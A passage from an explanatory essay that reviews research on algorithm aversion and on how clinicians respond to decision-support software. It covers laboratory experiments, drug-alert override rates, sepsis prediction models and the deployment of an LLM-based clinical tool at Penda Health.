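*Algorithm aversion* is more usefully defined narrowly, as giving a recommendation less weight because it came from an algorithm, when the algorithm's accuracy doesn't justify that. Showing it requires comparing how people respond to equally accurate advice from an algorithm and from a human. Suppose software and an equally accurate colleague each advise a pharmacist on doses. If the pharmacist moves 30% of the way toward the suggested dose whichever one it comes from, the pharmacist is discounting advice in general. If the figure is 30% for the software but 45%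 for the colleague, the pharmacist is averse to the algorithm. If the software is less accurate than the colleague, giving it less weight may be right.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes aversion based on beliefs about ability from a simple dislike of choosing an algorithm. Showing people the algorithm's track record could correct a mistaken belief, but it would not remove a dislike. People who pay for that dislike with their own money are acting on a personal preference, like a patient who would rather talk to a doctor, but when a manager acts on it at work, customers or shareholders pay.

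### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The term "algorithm aversion" became popular through *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which used five experiments to test what happens when people see an algorithm perform. In the first, 361 participants played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw real applicants' test scores, work experience, interview ratings and other data, and predicted the percentile at which each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model had the same information.

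The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts with the right answers. A third made its own forecasts and saw the model's as well, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose once, for all of the next ten applicants, whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. They earned a dollar for each of the chosen forecasts that fell within 5 percentiles of the right answer.

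People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it over their own, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38. They rated their confidence in the model at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed, even among those who had just seen themselves make larger errors than the model.

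Part of this drop in confidence was reasonable. In a later experiment, 1,036 people recruited online ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The model ranked 6 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen no forecasts expected it to get 30 exactly right, while those who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was closer to the truth.

But the model's errors were only about half as large as the participants', and many people understood that it was better. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of the people who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. This difference is good evidence of aversion in the narrow sense, because a belief that the model was worse cannot explain it.

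To test whether people prefer human judgment in general or only their own, Dietvorst and colleagues also had people choose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment. As before, seeing the model err made people less likely to choose it. But overall, they chose the model over a stranger more often than the earlier participants had chosen it over themselves.

Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model beat the human. They still chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. One reason may be that participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes, so they may have expected a person to improve after an error but not the model. That belief was wrong in this task. In the second experiment, participants' average error barely fell, from 29.1 percentiles while they practiced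 with feedback to 28.6 when they then forecast for money.

### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion* did not claim that people distrust algorithms in general, though it is often cited as proof that they do. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested the general claim and found the opposite. They showed 202 people the photograph in the example above and gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the man's true weight. Some people read that the figure came from other participants, and others read that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm had averaged other people's guesses. The weight of advice was 0.30 among those told it came from people and 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm.

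People also preferred algorithmic advice in less mathematical tasks. When they predicted the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the advice a weight of 0.37 if it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.21 if it was labeled as coming from people. When they predicted how attractive or funny a stranger would find a possible date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers described the dating experiment to 119 academics, mostly specialists in judgment and decision-making, and offered a prize for predicting the result. On average, the academics expected the algorithm label to lower the weight by 0.14.

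These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Nobody in Logg's experiments saw how accurate the advice had been, and people in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues had also preferred the model or been indifferent before they saw it err. People's choices also depended on who the human alternative was. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone a track record, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. The 88% is not very surprising, because the other participant was an anonymous stranger from the internet, while the model was described as the work of experienced transportation analysts.

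The two studies also measured different things. Someone who gives a model's advice a weight of 0.45 is using it a good deal, but might still refuse to let the model decide alone.

People who prefer algorithmic advice can still underuse it badly. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one random person and others that an algorithm had computed it from 314 people's estimates. The first group gave the advice a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been right. The second group gave it 0.34, when the researchers thought they should have adopted the algorithm's answer outright, a weight of 1. Participants therefore underused the algorithm's advice more, even though they gave it more weight.

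Professionals may behave differently. The same researchers gave forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date, to 70 people who worked in American national security and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from human forecasters, so this wasn't algorithm aversion. But discounting advice hurt their accuracy, and they forecast less accurately than the public when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's.

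### What explains both results

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals.

The results fit this pattern. People preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and preferred humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50), where *d* is the difference between people's responses to AI and to humans, measured in standard deviations. Neither preference was close to universal. If the responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging AI would be more favorable than a randomly chosen person judging a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

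Guessing a weight or a chart position seems to meet both conditions, which would explain most of what Logg and colleagues found. Watching a model err makes it look less capable, which would explain much of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. Two results fit less well. People preferred the algorithm's advice on choosing a date, even though that choice would seem to call for personal treatment. And some participants in the airline experiment rejected a model they still thought was better than they were.

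The −0.50 figure also overstates algorithm aversion in the narrow sense, because it includes cases where people thought AI was less capable, and they may have been right. The more relevant cases are those where AI seemed more capable but the task seemed personal. The effect in those cases is −0.43 with eight extreme results excluded, according to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*. Even some of this remaining aversion may be reasonable, since a patient with an unusual history has grounds to doubt advice based on average patients.

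Results also varied widely between studies. According to the supplement, an estimated 80% of comparable new studies under the conditions that favor AI would find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find mild aversion. All the studies date from 2022 or earlier, when few people had used a capable language model. The two conditions may still apply, but people have probably changed their minds about which tasks meet them.

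The preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for software, and stronger in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. The country comparisons may reflect many other differences between those countries.

The preference for AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behavior, so an employer's staff survey is likely to overestimate uptake. It was also stronger when each participant judged only an AI or only a human than when the same person judged both. Many employees can compare the two, because they work with both the software and experienced colleagues. A company can expect less resistance to an AI advisor that forecasts warehouse stock than to one that recommends which employees to promote, even if the two are equally accurate.

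### What makes people use an algorithm more

The best-tested remedy is to let people change the algorithm's answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted how many bicycles a rental system would lend out in a given hour. Participants knew that the model was off by 80 bikes on average. 51.1% chose the model when they could only use its forecasts unchanged, and 73.9% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes. The average error fell from 128 bikes to about 110.

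A rough calculation suggests that people's adjustments to the model's forecasts did little harm. If the model was off by 80 bikes for the people who accepted it unchanged, those who rejected it must have been off by about 179. If those who rejected the adjustable version did just as badly, the people who adjusted its forecasts were off by only about 85. Getting more people to use the model improved accuracy far more than their adjustments reduced it.

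A third group saw every forecast and could change it as much as they liked, without first having to decide whether to use the model. Their average error was 100 bikes. An employer could copy this arrangement by showing the recommendation in every case.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested transparency by showing half the participants charts of how temperature, time of day and the other inputs affected the model's forecasts. Among participants who then had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the charts used it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and looking at charts once before starting is a weak form of explanation.

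Staff at the fashion company Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, accepted more advice from a model they could not understand than from one they could. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store, in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the recommendation for half of the decisions was a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, which anybody could follow. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

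The researchers then interviewed ten of these employees, two managers and two of the developers. When the simple model recommended something surprising, employees invented an explanation for why it was wrong and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. The employees understood the formula, but they overestimated how well they understood the sales it was predicting. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. Employees couldn't troubleshoot the complex model in the same way, and they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

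The result undermines the common assumption that staff will follow a model once they can see how it works, but it does not show that explanations backfire in general. The complex model also used more data and had those colleagues' backing, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from its being hard to understand. An employee who trusted it more because it accounted for holidays was being sensible.

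*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had a larger average effect, at 0.55. These included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

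Some of these remedies would work just as well for a bad algorithm. Telling people that thousands of colleagues rely on a tool makes them follow its mistakes too, so a company should check that the advice is good before trying to make it more persuasive. Letting people adjust the output is safer, since they can still correct errors they notice.

### How much a laboratory bias can explain

The fashion retailer Zara is a useful test of whether algorithm aversion explains why staff ignore good recommendations, because researchers had years of records on what its managers did. Zara had developed software that recommended markdowns for its clearance sales, and in a 2008 pilot the software raised revenue by almost 6%. After the full launch in 2010, managers often ignored it.

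In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined seven clearance campaigns at Zara, where software recommended prices to managers. Many managers kept following their earlier rule of thumb, which based prices on how quickly stock would run out. They departed from the recommendations more often when the stock would take longer to sell. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers also departed from them more often when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers, if anything, tended to rely on the software more when they were busy.

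A general dislike of algorithms cannot explain this pattern, because the advice came from the same software whether stock was selling fast or slowly. Such a dislike could still have lowered uptake overall, which the study was not designed to measure. But the fix that worked was aimed at the old habit. Zara first showed managers the revenue figure that the software was designed to maximize, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point that showed whether the figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%.

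In the invented example with five steps between a recommendation and its benefit, people accept half of the recommendations they see, and about 15% of the possible benefit arrives. If aversion lowered acceptance by the full half a standard deviation from the *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis, the acceptance rate without aversion would be 69%. Eliminating aversion would then raise the share of the benefit that arrives to 21%. That is an improvement of more than a third, but 79% of the possible benefit would still be missing.

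The remedy would also help only the people who see the advice, and those who avoid it may be the people whose choices it would change most. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, studied a trial that offered people algorithmic advice on choosing health insurance. People were less likely to seek the advice if the researchers expected it to change their choices the most.

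Aversion could do more damage among executives, because one executive who distrusts algorithms can keep an AI advisor from a thousand employees who would have used it. An executive who doesn't distrust algorithms can do the same by assuming that other people do, as the academics in Logg's study assumed. The project manager in Flint, who doubted that residents would trust the model, may be an example.

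Neither Tapestry nor Zara compared how staff responded to the software's advice and to the same advice from a person, so the cases don't show how much of the resistance was to algorithms as such. Staff may have had other reasons, such as fear of blame or of looking dependent on a machine. A company could test this by collecting recommendations that its software and an experienced colleague had each made independently. It could then truthfully tell some employees that the advice came from the software and others that it came from the colleague.

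## Why clinicians dismiss computer alerts

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians patient-specific recommendations, reminders or alerts. Researchers have tested it since the 1970s, often with clinicians treating real patients. They have found that clinicians ignore good advice for many reasons that have little to do with disliking algorithms.

### Good advice that changed nothing

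In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five faculty specialists and three people junior to them. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but it was at least competitive with them.

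No hospital ever used MYCIN in routine care, for reasons its developers explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of typed questions, many about lab results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could have taken half an hour to an hour. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, so the developers doubted they would make the effort. Funding was also hard to find, and the developers wanted to move on to new research.

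MYCIN was never used in daily practice, so doctors had no chance to reject its advice. In a 1980 survey by its developers, doctors ranked the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for such a program. MYCIN could do this, but that didn't shorten the consultation. The team's next system, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy. It replaced a paper form that doctors had to fill in anyway, took five to seven minutes to use, and went into limited use at a Stanford clinic in 1981.

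Advice can also fail when it requires almost no effort from the doctor. Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) studied 1,921 patients who came to an urban teaching hospital with chest pain. In alternate five-week periods, doctors received a validated estimate of each patient's risk and a recommendation on where to treat the patient. Doctors admitted 52% of patients when they had the estimates and 51% when they did not, and sent 10% to the coronary care unit either way. The researchers found no difference even among low-risk patients.

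The estimates appeared on flowsheets and stickers, and nobody discussed them with the doctors. Displaying them more prominently on the page may help. *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) tested a similar estimate on 10,689 patients by printing it on the electrocardiogram, the heart tracing that doctors already read. Among patients whose hearts turned out not to be short of blood, unsupervised trainee doctors sent 56% home when the estimate was on the tracing and 45% when it was not. The gains appeared in particular hospitals and groups of doctors, so they are weaker evidence than an improvement across the whole trial.

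In a trial at a small rural hospital, doctors seem to have benefited from a tool without consulting it. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) reports that giving trainees cards with risk charts in alternate weeks made no difference to their decisions. But their use of the coronary care unit had already fallen sharply at least six months before the trial, after a talk that explained the tool. They had apparently learned which facts mattered and no longer needed the cards. Anyone who measured only how often doctors followed the cards would have missed this improvement, though the study was small and something else may have changed at the same time.

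### How often doctors override drug alerts

Modern hospital software checks prescriptions automatically, so doctors get warnings without asking for them. They dismiss most of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of drug alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that doctors overrode an average of 90% of warnings that two drugs may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the average for these warnings at 80%.

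These rates have hardly changed in twenty years. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites early studies with override rates of 58%, 88% and 95%, and recent ones with rates of 91% to 96%. But rates vary widely between hospitals, even within one country. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of alerts. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, the rate was 22% to 29%, depending on the department.

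Many overrides are justified. Doctors often explain that they will monitor the patient, or that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. Researchers check these reasons against guidelines and the patient's chart. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, researchers judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. In one study of outpatients, doctors overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts, and reviewers approved of 92% of those overrides. Doctors overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, but reviewers approved of 12% of those overrides.

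These judgments depend heavily on the reviewers' criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts from the same three years and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, even though it sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. The other overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Reviewers within a study usually agree closely, but that does not make studies with different standards comparable. Patient outcomes would be a better test, but only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review assessed them.

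Newer systems that use machine learning to make predictions appear to do much better. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, report that clinicians overrode 12% to 38% of alerts in four studies. This does not show that doctors follow AI more readily than older software, for several reasons:

- The range comes from four of the 50 studies in the review, and another passage in the same review says that only one study reported an override rate.
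- About three-quarters of the 50 studies tested the software on old records, where no clinician saw an alert. Teams that did put a system into use may have been more likely to publish its override rate if it was low.
- The figures may count different things. Overriding a drug alert means prescribing the drug anyway. A prediction that a patient may deteriorate often doesn't call for any one action, so a doctor can acknowledge it, do nothing and not show up as having overridden it.
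- A drug-checking system may fire several times for one patient. The two Saudi hospitals with the 95% override rate had 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients.

### When ignoring alerts is sensible

*Alert fatigue* is declining attention to alerts after many that were false or unimportant. High override rates are often cited as proof of it, but they may also come from doctors who consider each alert before dismissing it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 reviews included a way to measure alert fatigue, which was to count alerts. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses. They also point out that fatigued doctors would be expected to dismiss all kinds of alerts at similar rates, which the doctors in the outpatient study did not do.

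Records of genetic alerts about painkillers suggest the same kind of selective dismissal. According to figures in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. They overrode 60% when the patient had a record of taking such drugs and 4% when the patient did not. The override rate was 40% in both the first year and the last, four years later. This pattern doesn't look like declining attention, though some of the overrides may have been mistakes.

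Even good software produces mostly false alerts when the condition is rare. Suppose 2% of patients have a condition. An alert has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it fires for 80% of patients who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it does not fire for 90% of those who don't. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition, and the alert fires for 16 of them. It also fires for 98 of the other 980, so only 16 of the 114 alerts, or about 14%, are true.

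The table shows how this share changes if the sensitivity stays at 80%.

| Patients who have the condition | Specificity | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 2% | 95% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2% | 99% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 10% | 90% | 80 | 90 | 47% |

Raising the sensitivity helps much less. Even if the alert fired for all 20 patients who had the condition, only 17% of alerts would be true. The predictive systems in the review by Waldock and colleagues had an average sensitivity of 66% and specificity of 82%. For a condition that 2% of patients have, about 7% of the alerts from a system with those averages would be true.

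A doctor with perfect judgment would dismiss 86% of the alerts in the first row, so an override rate near 90% can be a sign that doctors are doing their job. But they have to check the alerts to find the true ones. If each check takes five minutes, 114 alerts take nine and a half hours, or about 36 minutes for each true alert, which is a good use of time if it saves lives.

Checking alerts may not be worthwhile if doctors would have noticed most of the patients anyway. Suppose 16 of 114 alerts are correct, and doctors would have noticed 14 of those 16 patients without them. The alerts then help only two patients, and finding each one takes almost five hours. Checking an alert is worthwhile if the chance that it is both correct and new to the doctor, multiplied by the benefit of acting on it, is greater than the benefit of spending that time on other patients. Here that chance is 2 in 114,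 so the benefit of acting on the alert has to be more than 57 times as large. It might be for a deadly infection but not for a mild rash. When it is not, it is sensible for a doctor to ignore these alerts and spend the time on other patients, even though the doctor will miss two patients whom the alerts correctly identified.

The greater danger is that doctors also dismiss alerts that deserve attention. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and overlook the true ones. If a hospital adds an excellent alert to a system that is usually wrong, doctors who have stopped reading the alerts won't find out that this one is better. Departments also have little reason to limit the alerts they add, because much of the harm falls on other departments, whose alerts get less attention.

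### Two systems for detecting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early antibiotics can save the patient, but the first signs are easy to mistake for something else, so an early warning could be valuable. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center.

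Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so a doctor would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one who had it. The model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

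Doctors had also already recognized sepsis in many of the patients the model correctly flagged. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about one in every 38 flagged stays. The benefit of checking alerts depends mostly on those patients. Epic has since revised the model, so these results describe the earlier version.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and studied its use at five hospitals. When an alert fired, a clinician could open a page in the patient's record, confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis and order treatment. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed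 38% of those they evaluated. If the rest of the evaluated alerts counted as overrides, the override rate would be 62%, far above the 12% to 38% in the review of predictive systems.

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom the alert had fired before they received antibiotics. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of about 19%. Henry and colleagues found that patients with prompt confirmation also got their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner.

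In this observational study, clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. They may have confirmed the clearest cases first, and those patients may have been more likely to survive anyway. Suppose half of 1,000 patients with sepsis have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death, while the other half have confusing symptoms and a 25% risk. Suppose also that clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, and that prompt confirmation has no effect on mortality. Mortality would still be 15% among the patients with prompt confirmation and 21% among the others.

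The researchers adjusted for differences like this where the records showed them, but a doctor at the bedside sees things that never get into the record. Prompt confirmation may also be more common when a ward is well staffed, which helps patients in other ways. The results show that busy clinicians will engage with an AI alert on a large scale, and that patients did better when clinicians engaged quickly. The delay in antibiotics plausibly explains the difference in deaths. But all the patients in the comparison had an alert, so the comparison cannot show how many would have died without TREWS. Measuring that would require randomly assigning patients or wards to have the alerts or not. Such a trial could also count unnecessary antibiotics among patients with false alerts, whom the mortality comparison left out. The senior researcher, Suchi Saria, founded a company that sells such software,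 so she had a financial interest in the results.

The TREWS alerts were probably more useful than Epic's, but the studies don't show by how much. They covered different hospitals and patients, and the Michigan researchers tested Epic's predictions without studying how clinicians responded.

### What decision support achieves, and which designs work

Randomized trials of decision support show a modest average benefit. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan et al., 2020) pooled 108 studies, nearly all randomized, with more than 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received recommended care, such as a vaccination or a test, by 5.8 percentage points.

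The effect on patients' health was smaller. In 30 trials that measured clinical results, the share of patients who reached a target such as healthy blood pressure rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points. As with medical guidelines, some of the benefit is lost after the doctor has acted. Improvements in care varied widely between trials. The most successful quarter improved care by 10 to 62 percentage points, and gains tended to be larger where few patients had been getting the recommended care beforehand.

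Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, looked for features that distinguish the successes. They reviewed 70 trials, and 68% of the systems significantly improved practice. Four features predicted success:

- clinicians got the advice automatically as part of their normal work
- it arrived at the time and place of the decision
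- it recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient
- a computer generated it

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice, compared with 18 of the 39 that lacked at least one. Automatic delivery mattered most. No system succeeded if clinicians had to look for the advice, so MYCIN would have failed too, however good its prescriptions were.

*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov et al., 2013) analyzed 162 randomized trials. Systems did better if they advised patients as well as clinicians, or required clinicians to give a reason for overriding the advice. Systems that displayed advice inside electronic charts or ordering software did worse than others, possibly because clinicians already saw too many alerts there and automatic delivery had lost some of its advantage as it became common. Systems also succeeded more often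 when their developers ran the trial, which suggests that some published results are too favorable.

Comparisons between trials can't prove that a feature caused a system's success, because developers who include one good feature probably take more care with everything else. Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert can become a formality. At the two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95% of alerts, they left no reason for 38% of them. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that a common answer like "will monitor" reveals little about whether the doctor was fatigued.

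A hospital can't count on getting the average result either. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 randomized trials of decision support for patients with kidney disease. In the four trials that could be pooled, decision support made correct dosing 76% more likely. But the trials differed so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a 25% reduction to a fourfold increase. Clinicians followed 17% to 74% of the advice. Time pressure was one reason for low compliance. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025) summarizes reviews of barriers, which also often cite extra workload and disrupted routines.

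Hospitals can reduce that burden by interrupting doctors less often. A system in Kenyan clinics did this by using traffic-light colors and interrupting only for the most serious concerns. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with alerts that doctors usually override for good reason, such as drug allergy warnings. Switching off all allergy warnings would be risky, since reviewers disagreed with 8% of the allergy overrides even in the outpatient study. A safer first step is to suppress the warning when the record shows that the patient has since taken the same drug without a reaction.

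## Clinical trials in which AI advice changed decisions, and whether patients benefited

The Kenyan clinics with traffic-light alerts belong to Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. These officers treat everything from coughs to heart disease, often with no senior colleague to ask. In February 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that sends their patient notes to a large language model and returns comments.

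### Advice on request

In the first version of the tool, officers had to click a button in the patient's record and choose what they wanted feedback on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did so in about 60% of visits. That figure probably describes a late stage of the tool's use, because *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that officers used it in 22% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, with use rising from 4% to 47% over the period. The evaluation also warns that overconfidence leads people to underuse advice they have to request, so an officer who is wrong but confident is unlikely to click the button.

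Officers who did click often ignored correct, actionable feedback. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from mid-2024. The AI's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but officers left their notes unchanged in 62%. A response can follow the guidelines overall and still contain one bad suggestion, and the reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 cases. Of these, 67 ended up in the final notes, so low uptake gave patients little protection from bad advice.

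Penda's own quality team had found no harmful advice in an earlier audit of 100 cases. If the true rate was 7.8%, as in the larger review, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be less than one in a thousand. Either the tool had changed or the two groups of reviewers had different standards.

### Alerts at the right moment

The second version, from January 2025, checks the notes in the background each time an officer moves to the next section. A green checkmark means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can leave the decision unchanged.

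Penda first planned to run the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because the officer had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The check also had to be fast for the same reason, so Penda used GPT-4o, a fast OpenAI model, and got the average response time below three seconds.

Setting the threshold for a red alert was harder. Missing vital signs trigger one because an officer can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. The requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have drastically changed how officers took notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue. It added the green checkmark after noticing that officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

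Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of its officers, and at first the alerts changed almost nothing. Penda mainly measured the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of some part of the notes still gave a red result. The software also ran invisibly for the other officers so that Penda could compare the two groups, and both started with 35% to 40% of visits left in red. Some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and the system had slowed down under heavy use. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that officers often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were.

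In March, Penda began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers explained why the tool mattered. Penda also told each officer their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not. The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, so officers seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

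Coaching does not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable. Some officers may also have learned to write notes that avoided alerts without treating patients differently. Coaching also did not work for everyone, since the officers who ignored the most alerts were getting worse again by the end.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits from this rollout. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. During the coaching period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, the latter a drop from about 57% of visits to 49%. In the month before the coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could be due to chance.

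The improvement came with longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

Patients' reports showed no clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but about 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call. Such reports may also be a poor measure of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for treatment than patients who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

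One infant in the AI group died after coming in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

### The randomized trial

A larger test of patient outcomes began in April 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool in one visit would still know it in the next.

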